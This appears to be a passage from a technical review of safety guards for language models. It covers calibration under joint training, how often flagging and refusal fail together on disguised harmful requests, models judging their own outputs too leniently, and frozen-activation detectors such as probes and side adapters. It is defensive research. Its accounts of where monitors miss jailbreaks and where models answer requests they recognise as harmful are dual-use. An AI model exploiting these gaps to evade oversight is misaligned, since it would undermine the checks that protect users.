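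Only the harmful requests moved towards the harmless side. The harmless requests stayed where they were, and none crossed the threshold. If the harmful mean in the worked example fell from +2 to 0 and the harmless mean stayed at −2, the guard would flag 50.0% of harmful items and still flag 15.9% of harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.76. Lowering the threshold would recover some of the lost detection but flag more harmless items. The probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost as well as before because the two groups started so far apart. On harder prompts, the same movement could worsen the ranking, which a new threshold can't fix.

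Fine-tuning also disturbed unrelated information at that position. Cao and colleagues trained a second probe to tell long requests from short ones, and it kept a median of 58% of its separation in the models that refused less and 72% in the others. The same general disturbance could degrade a guard's verdict, but the study probed chat models that had not been trained to write verdicts, and the fine-tuning data contained no flagging examples.

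For a model that learns both jobs, the first of several plausible causes is vocabulary. Refusals often contain words such as "unsafe" and "harmful", and training on them could make those words more likely for any input, which would raise every score. No one seems to have tested this, but Liu and colleagues found that verdicts can depend heavily on single words. Replacing a blank prompt with the word "unsafe" lowered Llama Guard's probability of "safe" from 75.5% to 18.2%, and Llama Guard 3's from 90.5% to 53.1%.

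Refusal training could also raise some scores more than others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-1.5B as it learned to refuse toxic prompts, and found that it started refusing harmless ones early in training. The paper attributes this to the similarity between toxic prompts and harmless ones that look toxic, which makes a training step on one affect the other. If verdicts behaved like refusals, the scores of harmless look-alikes would rise towards those of harmful items, and no bias term could separate them again. The paper measured only refusals, so this is also a hypothesis.

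Changing the share of harmful examples should have a more predictable effect. A guard trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe items learns to treat them as equally common. If the developer doubles the number of safe examples, for instance by adding labelled prompts from the responding data, which are mostly harmless, the ideal log-odds of harm drop by ln 2, or about 0.69. In the worked example, the detection rate would fall from 84.1% to 74.3% and the false-flag rate from 15.9% to 8.9%.

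In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, a guard passed more borderline items after its developers doubled the safe training examples, which fits this prediction. The developers used this effect to find controversial items. They trained one model with extra safe examples and another with extra unsafe ones, and labelled an item controversial when the two disagreed. But they describe the model with extra safe examples as tending to predict "unsafe", the reverse of the earlier result. They give no figures for either statement, so the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

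Training a guard on response data could also affect its confidence, perhaps for the better. *Disentangling the Roles of Target-Side Transfer and Regularization in Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) found that adding a small amount of training data for translation into other languages made an English–German model less overconfident and better calibrated. The study measured confidence in the words of a translation, and a guard's confidence in a choice between two labels may behave differently.

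Lek and colleagues trained a guard that scores a text under each label and also learns to reconstruct the text given its correct label. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 8.75%, the lowest of 13 guards, compared with 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 10.9% for WildGuard and 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard. However, the guards differ in their base models and training data. When Lek and colleagues used the same weights to predict a verdict token directly, average F1 fell from 86.0% to 79.2%, but they did not report ECE for that version. The low error could therefore come from the reconstruction training, the way the guard computes its score, or the underlying model.

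They also found that a guard's judgement of a reply can depend on the prompt before it. When they attached the same safe reply to an unsafe prompt instead of a safe one, Qwen3Guard labelled the reply unsafe 42 percentage points more often, and WildGuard 31 points more often. The labels from two guards that use separate instructions for prompts and replies hardly changed. A joint model has even more roles to separate, and a threshold chosen on prompts may be wrong for replies.

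### Testing calibration before and after

No published study appears to have measured a guard's calibration before and after the guard was also trained to respond. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) calls calibration in multi-task learning "relatively under-explored", and its own multi-task experiment concerns 40 attributes of faces in photographs.

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to a test of how a second objective affects calibration. Jiang and colleagues trained one model both to label replies and to provide a reward signal for training chat models, using the log-odds of its verdict words for both. The reward loss trains the model to give the same reply a higher safety score under a lenient policy than under a strict one. Calibration got worse when they removed the examples that varied the policy's strictness.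 But a reward model scores other models' replies and doesn't write its own, and they regard joint training as a requirement of their design, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of a second objective.

A direct test would train three kinds of guard from the same base model, using the same flagging examples. The first would learn only to flag. The second would also learn to respond safely, at several values of γ. The third would learn to flag and to write about unrelated subjects, such as cooking, with as many response tokens as the second. Including the third would separate the effect of learning safe responses from the effect of diluting the flagging data with other text.

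The researcher would save both verdict logits for every test item, along with the total probability of the two verdict words. They would then use a labelled calibration set to fit the T and b that best convert each guard's scores into true log-odds. In the worked example, the uniform shift gives T = 1 and b = 2. Doubled scores and worse ranking both give T = 2 and b = 0, so the researcher would also have to compare AUROC and recall at 1% false positives to tell them apart.

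If the joint guard matches the flag-only guard on those two measures, and T and b lower its ECE to the flag-only guard's level, recalibration can repair any damage from learning to respond. If the joint guard's recall at 1% false positives stays lower, it has lost some ability to flag harm. The safety responses are the likely cause if the guard trained on unrelated writing shows no such loss.

A few variations would test the suspected causes. Rewriting the refusals to avoid "safe" and "unsafe" would show whether vocabulary affects the scores. Changing the share of harmful labels should change b by a known amount. The guards should score a fixed set of replies from other models as well as the joint model's own, so that a change in the joint model's replies isn't mistaken for a change in how the guards score them.

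Setting a threshold for a 1% false positive rate requires many harmless test items. With 10,000, about 100 would be falsely flagged, and the standard error of the rate would be 0.1 percentage points. With the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, the threshold would depend on two or three prompts.

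## When flagging and responding fail on the same inputs

A jointly trained model could match separate models on recall, calibration and refusals and still let more harmful requests through. When a system uses both flagging and refusal as defences, it answers a harmful request only if it neither flags nor refuses it. Separate accuracy scores for flagging and refusal don't measure how often both fail on the same request.

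### How often both layers fail

Let a be the share of harmful requests that the flag misses, b the share that the model would wrongly answer, and ρ the correlation between the two errors across harmful requests. The share that gets past both is

P(both fail) = ab + ρ √(a(1 − a) b(1 − b)).

Suppose the flag misses 5% of harmful requests and the model wrongly answers 10%. If the errors are independent, their correlation ρ is 0, and 0.5% of harmful requests are both missed and answered. Correlated errors add ρ × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90), or about 0.065ρ, to that rate. A correlation of 0.5 therefore adds 3.3 percentage points, raising the rate to 3.8%. The rate can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates, here 5%, which it reaches when ρ is about 0.69.

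Now suppose joint training improves both skills, so that the flag misses 4% of harmful requests and the model wrongly answers 8%, but also raises the correlation between the two failures from 0 to 0.5. About 3.0% of harmful requests then get through, six times as many as before.

For harmless requests, overlapping errors are an advantage because either error alone blocks the request. If the flag wrongly catches 3% of harmless requests and the model refuses 5%, then 7.9% are blocked when the errors are independent and 6.0% when their correlation is 0.5. A developer therefore needs to measure the overlap separately on harmful and harmless requests.

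### Why the errors might coincide

Even systems that share nothing would fail on some of the same requests, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are plain, and the flag misses 1% of these while the model answers 2%. The other 10% are disguised, and the rates for these are 41% and 82%. The averages are still 5% and 10%. Even if the errors are independent within each group, 3.4% of all harmful requests get past both layers, and the correlation between the two layers' failures is 0.44. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.646 between the failures of two probes on one network, only 0.026 more than would be expected without a shared mechanism.

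Shared training data could add to this overlap. If a joint data set wrongly treats some kind of harmful request as harmless, the model learns both the wrong flag and the wrong response from the same examples. Shared features could also add to it. If the backbone doesn't represent that a coded message is about a weapon, the model can't use that information to flag the message or to refuse it. The family of jailbreaks that HARC barely affected seems to be an example of this second problem.

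Separate guard and chat models can also fail on the same inputs. If they are built from the same base, they start with the same pretraining data and features, and their developers may fine-tune them on the same public safety data. Llama Guard and Llama 2 Chat, for example, were both built from Llama 2.

A joint model can also read its own flag before it responds. If it refuses exactly the requests it flags as harmful, it wrongly answers only the 5% of harmful requests that it fails to flag, half as many as before. But all of that 5% gets past both layers, ten times as much as with independent errors, because the model no longer refuses any of the requests it failed to flag.

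The damage comes entirely from the model being less cautious with inputs flagged "safe". If it refuses every input flagged "harmful" and stays as cautious as before with the rest, only 0.5% of harmful inputs get through.

### Recognising a harmful request and answering it anyway

Existing chat models often make the two errors on different requests. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) compared each model's judgements of 500 disguised harmful requests with its answers to them. A GPT model assessed whether the answers were harmful. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

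| | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the request as harmful | 40.2% | 26.4% |
| Did not recognise it | 12.6% | 20.8% |

Llama gave harmful answers to 47.2% of the requests, even though it recognised more than half of those requests as harmful. Blocking every request it recognised as harmful would have cut harmful answers to 20.8%. If failing to recognise a harmful request and answering it harmfully were independent, blocking would have cut them to 15.8%, so the correlation between the two failures was about 0.21. It was 0.18 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and about −0.1 for a Qwen model and a Gemma model, with a sampling error of roughly 0.04. These correlations might be higher on a mixture of plain and disguised requests, for the reason given above.

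The paper also covers attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. The models put more attention on the harmful words when judging a request than when answering it. This may explain why the same weights could detect harm in one task but miss it in the other.

When Llama was instructed to judge each request first and let the judgement guide its answer, its average rate of unsafe answers fell from 57% to 1%. Following its original judgements can't easily explain such a large drop, because Llama had missed a third of the 500 disguised requests. Unless the requests in this test were much easier to recognise, the instructions must also have improved recognition or made the model more cautious in general.

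*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports a similar effect for ordinary tasks that involve harmful text from the user. Asking models to do a safety check before the task reduced the rate of harmful responses to below 5% in several of them, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. Telling the models to skip the check raised the rate only slightly above its usual level, which suggests that most of them weren't checking by default.

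A self-flag also raises false alarms, and a model could catch more harm without a self-flag by refusing more often. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* therefore compares detectors that read a model's activations with the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate, and finds the detectors no better. A detector can still help if it catches harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse, as happened in this paper, but the operator has to weigh those extra catches against the extra false alarms.

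### Training the response to follow the flag

Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked on the earlier 2025 study, went on to close the gap in *SDGO*, using reinforcement learning with the model as its own judge. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, then labels the prompt and each answer "harmful" or "safe". A safe answer gets a reward of 1 if the model judged the prompt harmful and 0.5 if it judged the prompt safe. A harmful answer gets −1 or −0.5 in the same two cases. If the model judges that a safe answer isn't appropriate to the prompt, the reward changes sign.

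This reward can't correct an error that the model makes both when it responds and when it judges the response. Suppose the model mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, then labels its harmful answer safe and appropriate. The answer earns 0.5. If the model labels a refusal inappropriate, the refusal earns −0.5, so training favours the harmful answer.

On familiar kinds of attack, SDGO removed almost all mismatches, where the model flagged a request but answered it harmfully, or missed it but handled it safely. The mismatch rate fell from 36% to 0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 68% to 1% for Qwen2.5 7B. After SDGO, neither model answered harmfully in that test, so no requests were both missed and answered harmfully. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 6% to 10% for Llama and from 2% to 6% for Qwen.

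Ding and colleagues also tested the models on a new set of harmful requests, using two familiar attacks and two new ones. The last column of the table is the second column minus the third, and shows what would get past an operator who blocked every flagged request.

| Model and training | Harmful answers | Flagged but answered | Past both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 28% | 23% | 5% |
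| Llama, ordinary safety fine-tuning | 6% | 2% | 4% |
| Llama, SDGO | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen, original | 51% | 28% | 23% |
| Qwen, ordinary safety fine-tuning | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| Qwen, SDGO | 3% | 0% | 3% |

For Llama, SDGO was best on every measure. For Qwen, it halved the harmful answers compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but the flag caught none of the rest. With blocking, the fine-tuned model would have let through 2% and the SDGO model 3%. That difference is only a few requests and could be due to rounding or chance, but it illustrates the risk in closing the gap between flagging and responding. A model that answers requests it flags as harmful is unsafe on its own, but its flag can be used as a second layer to block those answers.

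Ding and colleagues then trained three versions of Qwen on 2,520 more harmful prompts, but only to judge them. Harmful answers fell from 3% to 0% in the SDGO model and from 51% to 46% in the original model, and stayed at 6% in the model with ordinary fine-tuning. They conclude that SDGO had linked the two skills, so that better flagging improved the responses. A three-point drop from such a low starting rate is weak evidence for that. If they are right, though, mistakes in later flagging data could also affect the responses.

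### Leniency toward its own answers

Flagging and responding may also fail together because a model judges its own replies too kindly. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as judges of their own code and actions. In one test, a model rated whether its code changes were correct. When the code appeared in a user message in a new conversation, the ratings separated working code from faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated code from its own previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in one reply.

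The weights were the same in all three cases, so the difference came from the layout of the conversation. Stating who wrote the code usually changed the rating by less than half a point on a ten-point scale, and longer reasoning did not consistently help. When the model rated another model's code in the same layouts, AUROC stayed at 0.99, so a test on stored examples would have missed the problem.

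SELF-GUARD and the red-flag method both put the flag in the same reply as the answer, where Khullar and colleagues found the bias strongest. The bias may be smaller in these two systems because they were trained to flag their own text, whereas the models Khullar and colleagues tested were only asked for ratings. An operator can largely avoid the bias by having the model judge the reply in a new conversation, which takes a second run of the model.

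A new conversation doesn't remove errors that come from the weights. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh conversation, without knowing which model had written them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it was the judge's own, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those ratios, a judge that accepted 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

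Hiding the answer didn't help much either. When a model retried a question it had gotten wrong, without seeing its first answer, its new answer agreed with the old error 79% of the time. The model seems to have misread the image the same way both times. If the same happens with harm, a model that mistakes a dangerous request for a harmless one when responding would probably make the same mistake when flagging.

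Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that uncertainty about hard questions is a simpler explanation for much apparent favouritism. They repeated four studies in which models chose between their own answer and another model's. Where the judge's answer was worse, they replaced it with a similarly bad answer from a third model, and the judges often still chose the bad answer. Uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant.

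Jin and colleagues' result may have a similar cause, since a model makes errors on questions that are hard for it. A joint model lets the harmful request through under either explanation, but the remedies differ. Hiding authorship could correct a model's bias towards its own answers. If the model fails to recognise that a request is dangerous, the operator needs a guard that can detect what the model misses.

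### Separate weights, similar errors

Having another model do the flagging helps most if that model is unlike the first. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models check solutions to problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured the gain from a checker as the share of accepted solutions that were correct, minus the solver's accuracy. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the solutions the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Across 21 chat and reasoning models, gains were smallest when a model checked its own solutions, somewhat larger when the checker and solver were different models from the same family, and largest when they were from different families. The more two models' solutions resembled each other, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes.

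The gain from self-checking was small partly because the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models already checked their work while solving, in 96% and 73% of their outputs respectively, which left less for a second check to find.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models, when two were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. In a comparison of 349 models, agreement was higher between models with the same developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. One pair was similar to a guard and a chat model built from the same base. It consisted of a text-only Llama model and an image-handling model apparently built on it, which gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

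Models from different developers can also fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the legal questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. A majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

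None of these figures can be used as ρ in the formula for two safety layers. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, so their 60% is how often the models made the same mistake, not how often they failed together. A flag can be wrong in only one way for each request, so two wrong flags on the same request always agree.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave 6,000 prompts, about half of them labelled malicious, to seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 prompts. Of these, 159 drew a harmful response from only one model and 18 from all seven. Another 43 drew harmful responses from all three Gemma models and no others.

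The three Gemma models therefore failed together on at least 61 prompts. If their errors had been independent, the number would have been about four, even if only malicious prompts could cause a failure. Every model failed on 18 of the prompts, which suggests that those were difficult. The other 43 suggest a cause that the Gemma models share, perhaps training data or methods. One AI judge labelled all the responses, so if it repeated a mistake on one prompt, that could also look like a shared failure. These were all failures in responding, and the study didn't test whether a Gemma-based guard would fail to flag the same 43 prompts.

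### Measuring the effect of joint training

A researcher could measure how much joint training adds to the overlap in failures by having a joint model and matched single-task models judge and answer the same harmful requests, with thresholds set to give equal false-alarm rates. Adding a guard built on a different base model would show how much of the overlap comes from the shared base. No published study appears to have made this comparison. It would need a large test set, because if flagging and responding both fail on only 0.5% of harmful requests, 1,000 requests would yield about five such failures.

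The cross-model test in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* suggests a way to tell whether flagging and responding fail together because joint training couples their errors or because the inputs are hard. The test takes prompts that one model refuses and another answers, and compares how closely the first model's harm score follows each model's behaviour. A score that measured only how harmful a prompt looks to any model would follow neither more closely than the other. If joint training couples the errors, a joint model's flag should follow that model's refusals on these prompts more closely than a separately trained guard's flag does.

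## Sharing a model's computation without sharing its training

A developer can protect the responder from interference by never letting the flagging data change its weights. A detector can still use what the responder has learned by reading the activations the responder computes anyway.

### What freezing guarantees

Let θ stand for the responder's weights and φ for the detector's. The responder turns a prompt x into activations h(x; θ) and then into an answer. The detector turns the same activations into a harm score, D(h(x; θ); φ). With θ frozen, a training step changes only φ:

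φ_new = φ − η ∂L_flag/∂φ.

The probability of every possible answer depends only on θ, which is frozen, so no amount or kind of training on flagging data can change it. This follows from the design and needs no experiment. The service as a whole can still turn away harmless users if the detector over-flags and the operator blocks every flagged message. Freezing θ also rules out any improvement that learning to flag might have brought to the responses.

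The detector has no such protection when the developer updates the responder, because changing θ changes the activations the detector reads. Suppose a probe scores activations (a, b) by their first number, and the average activations are (4, 0) for harmful prompts and (0, 0) for harmless ones. If an update moves the harmful average to (0, 4), the two averages are as far apart as before, but the old probe gives both groups an average score of 0. A new probe that reads the second number would work as well as the old one did before the update.

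*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model made existing probes less accurate, and that retraining the probes on the new activations recovered most of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning for privacy did the most damage to probes that detect private information, while safety fine-tuning left the probe for refusal and compliance fairly stable. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes on a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps.

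Other updates do much less harm to probes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes trained on four base models still worked, unchanged, on later models built from them. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied probes that identify who wrote a text. Probes that read the text itself lost little when moved from a base model to its post-trained version. At the last position, where the answer begins, even probes trained on the post-trained version did worse than the base model's probes in four of six model families, on at least one set of texts. Cao and colleagues' harm probes also held up better at the request than at the end of the prompt.

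Repairing a probe can take little work. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* restored its probes in all nine cases by fitting a linear map, plus a shift, between the old and new activations, without labels. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) used unlabelled text to move probes to other models and found that mean-shift probes, which need no tuning, transferred best. An operator still needs some labelled examples to recheck the threshold after each update.

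Refitting the probe matters even more if the developer drops the freeze and trains the responder on the probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) did this, and the refitted probes' direction turned by up to about 90 degrees. The probe could still detect harm as long as it was updated to match the changing activations.

### Probes and one retrained layer

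A linear probe is the smallest useful detector. It computes

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where training sets only the list of weights w and the constant b. Cunningham and colleagues, working at Anthropic in 2025, compared several probes with larger detectors. They trained each one on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which tried to obtain information about biological weapons. The detectors saw only the prompt, and the responder was a model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family.

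A probe must combine scores from many tokens. Take a prompt of 1,000 tokens in which ten consecutive tokens score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1. The average is 0.108, so a short harmful passage barely changes it. An exponential moving average instead updates a running score at each token. If each update averages the old running score with the new token's score, the highest value reached in this example is about 0.90, and the probe reports that value. Cunningham and colleagues also tried a suffix probe, which adds a question about biological harm to the end of the prompt and reads the activations at the last token.

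The largest of the low-compute detectors was a copy of the model's final layer, retrained to complete a sentence about the prompt with "harmful" or "not". The table compares these detectors with separate classifiers and gives the computation each requires as a share of the main model's. The figures for the two simpler probes and the retrained layer are illustrative because Anthropic does not disclose the model's design.

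| Detector | Extra cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on averaged activations | 0.1% | Below a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe with moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Near a separate classifier costing 25% |

On this task, the detector with one retrained layer was also almost as accurate as a copy of the main model retrained in full on the same data, even though the rest of its network stayed frozen. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one.

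The partly trained detectors had a higher loss on prompts like those in the training set than fully trained classifiers with similar test performance. Cunningham and colleagues think the larger model's features helped the detectors generalise to unfamiliar prompts, which would make up for a worse fit to the training data. They add that the small classifiers might have done better with more training data. They also note that nobody had yet tested any of the detectors against people specifically trying to defeat them.

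The study did not include a jointly trained model, so the researchers' reasons for not training the main model to classify, such as the risk of side effects, remain untested.

### Two paths through the same weights

An adapter can change the computation throughout the network and still leave the responder intact, if the operator switches it off before the model writes. Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Guard*, built a guard for phones and other small devices this way. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, adds to a weight matrix W the product of two thin matrices:

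W_guard = W + (α/r) AB,

where r is the number of columns in A and α is a scaling constant. The guarding path uses W_guard and a classification head. The generating path uses W and the original output layer, which is exactly the original chat model.

LoRA-Guard's adapter and head add about 10 million parameters to Llama 3.1 8B, whereas a separate guard such as Llama Guard 3 adds 8 billion. Sharing the model's weights saves memory, but it saves much less computation. The adapter changes the activations, so the guard can't reuse those from the generating path and has to run the network again.

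To test whether the adapters helped, Elesedy and colleagues also trained a classification head alone on the frozen features. They evaluated both versions on BeaverTails, a set of prompts and replies labelled for harm. Across three Llama models, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.91 to 0.93 for the head alone and 0.94 to 0.95 with adapters. On the 8-billion-parameter model, adapters cut the false positive rate from 30% to 15% at the default threshold while recall fell from 91% to 88%, so they did more than make the guard flag less often.

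The guarantee about responses didn't make the flags reliable on other data. On OpenAI's moderation set, the LoRA-Guard models flagged about half of the harmless prompts, compared with 17% for Llama Guard 3 8B. Elesedy and colleagues attribute this to BeaverTails, which has a low threshold for labelling content unsafe. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a newer guard that also uses LoRA adapters trained on a frozen Llama 3.1 8B, one for flagging and another for reconstructing its reasons.

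### A side network that reads every layer

Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) avoid the second run in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*. Their adapters (DSA) form a small network beside the responder. This network reuses the responder's activations but sends nothing back, so the two can run at the same time.

They built three versions on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B. The simplest is a linear probe. The next adds small nonlinear layers that read each layer of Qwen. The largest, a ladder network, is a scaled-down language model with 25 million parameters that receives input from every layer of Qwen.

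For comparison, they trained the same shrunken model without those connections and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 itself into a separate 7-billion-parameter guard. The table gives AUROC on subtle hate speech (ToxiGen), unsafe user prompts (AEGIS2.0), unsafe replies (BeaverTails) and factual errors in summaries (SummEdits).

| Detector | Extra compute | ToxiGen | AEGIS2.0 | BeaverTails | SummEdits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
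| Separate guard, 25M | Under 1% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Linear probe | Under 1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Small layers beside each layer | Under 1% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Ladder network | Under 1% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Separate guard, 7B | 100% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The ladder network scored higher than the large guard on both safety sets, with 0.93 against 0.90 on AEGIS2.0 and 0.93 against 0.91 on BeaverTails. But the 7B guard oddly did no better on AEGIS2.0 than a model with 25 million parameters, and Krishna and colleagues say they may not have found the right training settings for it. It is therefore fair to treat the ladder network and the guard as about equal, and the results don't show that frozen features are better than trained ones.

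The ladder network's lead over the small separate guard is easier to interpret, because the main difference is access to Qwen's activations. With that access, the ladder network scored 0.03 higher on the two safety sets and 0.27 higher on SummEdits. Checking a summary takes more understanding than a 25-million-parameter model has, and the ladder network can draw on Qwen's.

### Using the flag to switch on safer answers

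Krishna and colleagues also used a side network to change the responses. This adapter produces its own logits for the next token, z_adapter, and the system blends them with the responder's logits:

P(next token) = softmax[λ z_base + (1 − λ) z_adapter].

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. Suppose the next token can only begin a refusal or an answer. The base model gives these two options logits of 1 and 3, and the adapter gives them 4 and 0. If the two sets of logits are averaged, with λ as the base model's share, the chance of a refusal is 12% at λ = 1, 73% at λ = 0.5 and 98% at λ = 0. The base weights never change, so an operator can choose a different λ for each prompt.

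In the gated version, a DSA classifier trained on AEGIS2.0 decides whether the adapter takes part. If it labels the prompt safe, λ is 1 and the base model answers as usual. Otherwise, the adapter contributes to the response. Krishna and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, a chat model without explicit safety training, rather than Qwen. StrongREJECT measures how much convincing help a model gives with forbidden requests, and MT-Bench measures ordinary conversation and instruction following.

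| Method | Fall in StrongREJECT score | MT-Bench score kept | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA safety training | 93% | 90% | None |
| Side network, always on | 45% | 91% | Under 1% |
| Side network, gated | 93% | 98% | Under 2% |
| Last two layers duplicated, always on | 86% | 92% | About 6% |
| Last two layers duplicated, gated | 83% | No discernible loss | Under 8% |

The gated side network matched ordinary safety training on StrongREJECT and lost 2% of the MT-Bench score instead of 10%. This was possible because gating let the adapter take over completely on flagged prompts (λ = 0) without affecting most other prompts. When the adapter was always on, lowering λ below 0.4 quickly damaged its writing.

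That damage also casts some doubt on the 93%. StrongREJECT gives a low score to any unhelpful answer, including a badly written one, as Krishna and colleagues point out for an earlier version of the adapter. Some of the apparent safety may therefore come from poor text on flagged prompts. MT-Bench is a weak test of over-refusal because few of its prompts look harmful.

The gate makes the response depend on the flag. If the classifier misses a harmful request, it goes to an unprotected Zephyr, so nearly every missed flag in the joint-miss formula would also count as a harmful answer. Ordinary safety training doesn't have this single point of failure. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge the dependence and suggest replacing or combining classifiers, which the design allows without retraining the responder.

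### Scoring each token as it appears

*ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) scores a reply token by token, using a small multilayer network that reads the chat model's last-layer activations alongside the layer that predicts the next token. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, scoring takes about 0.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 48 for generating the token.

The paper calls the chat model a "pre-trained feature extractor" but never explicitly says that it is frozen. It reports training 0.4% to 3.7% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, depending on the head's depth. Those figures make sense only if the rest of the network stays fixed, in which case ShieldHead gives the same guarantee as a probe.

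The training data has labels for whole prompts and replies, but the head has to classify individual tokens, and an unsafe reply contains many harmless words like "the". Xuan and colleagues start by giving every token the label of its text. During training, they average the activations of the tokens that the head classifies most confidently in each class, and gradually shift each token's label towards the class whose average it most resembles. Compared with training on whole texts alone, using the uncorrected token labels gave slightly worse results, and using the corrected ones gave better results.

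ShieldHead can also be compared fairly closely with a fully trained guard. Built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on pairs from WildGuard's data, it had an average F1 of 79.3 on prompts and 84.3 on replies. A WildGuard model built on Gemma 2 9B scored 77.1 and 82.9. ShieldHead's lead is small, but the comparison gives no sign that freezing the base model lowered its scores.

The evidence for individual tokens is weaker. On 30 hand-labelled conversations, the head's F1 was 84.7%. The annotators marked every token after the first unsafe one as unsafe, so 65% of the tokens were labelled unsafe, and a detector that flagged every token would have an F1 of 78.6%.

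The streaming guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* looks similar, but it is a separate Qwen3 model that shares nothing with the responder while it runs. It receives the user's prompt and then each token of the assistant's reply. One head on its last layer classifies prompts and another classifies replies. The report describes optimising the two heads jointly but does not specify whether training also changes the guard's backbone. Either way, training the guard does not change the responder, which has separate weights.

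The Qwen team had several models continue a reply from each token to find where the reply turned unsafe. A token counted as the turning point if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text so far unsafe. The three sizes of the streaming guard had average F1 scores of 86.3, 89.1 and 88.3 on English prompts, compared with 88.1, 89.3 and 90.0 for the versions that write a verdict.

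*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) also scores every token with a linear head on its own backbone, a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters. An operator therefore can't tell from a token-level head whether a guard reuses the responder's computation.

### Combining a probe with a separate classifier

A separate classifier can cover some of a probe's gaps, but only if the two make different mistakes.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on conversations in which testers had tried to obtain dangerous information. A probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, although all the detectors had learned from similar data. Averaging the probe's logits with the classifier's let fewer harmful answers through than using either detector alone. The researchers chose the weights for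 each average on the test set, which biases the results in favor of the combinations, but equal weights did nearly as well for this pair.

They then ran a combined system on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. The other systems in the paper, none of which used a probe, flagged between 0.036% and 0.073%, so the low rate isn't specific to the probe. The result does show that a detector built partly on a responder's activations can work without interrupting many users. The correlations compare detectors with each other, so they don't show how often the probe and the responder's own refusals fail together.

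### Why freezing cost DIRECTOR more

Freezing the language model took away about 40% of DIRECTOR's gain in safe replies. The detectors above lost little or nothing by it.

DIRECTOR's loss may be due to its size, since its chat model had 400 million parameters and most of the models above have billions. Between 2 and 27 billion parameters, however, size made little difference to ShieldHead. Moving from Gemma 2 2B to 27B raised its average F1 from 78.2 to 78.9 on prompts and from 83.6 to 84.6 on replies. If size explains DIRECTOR's loss, most of the effect must occur below 2 billion parameters.

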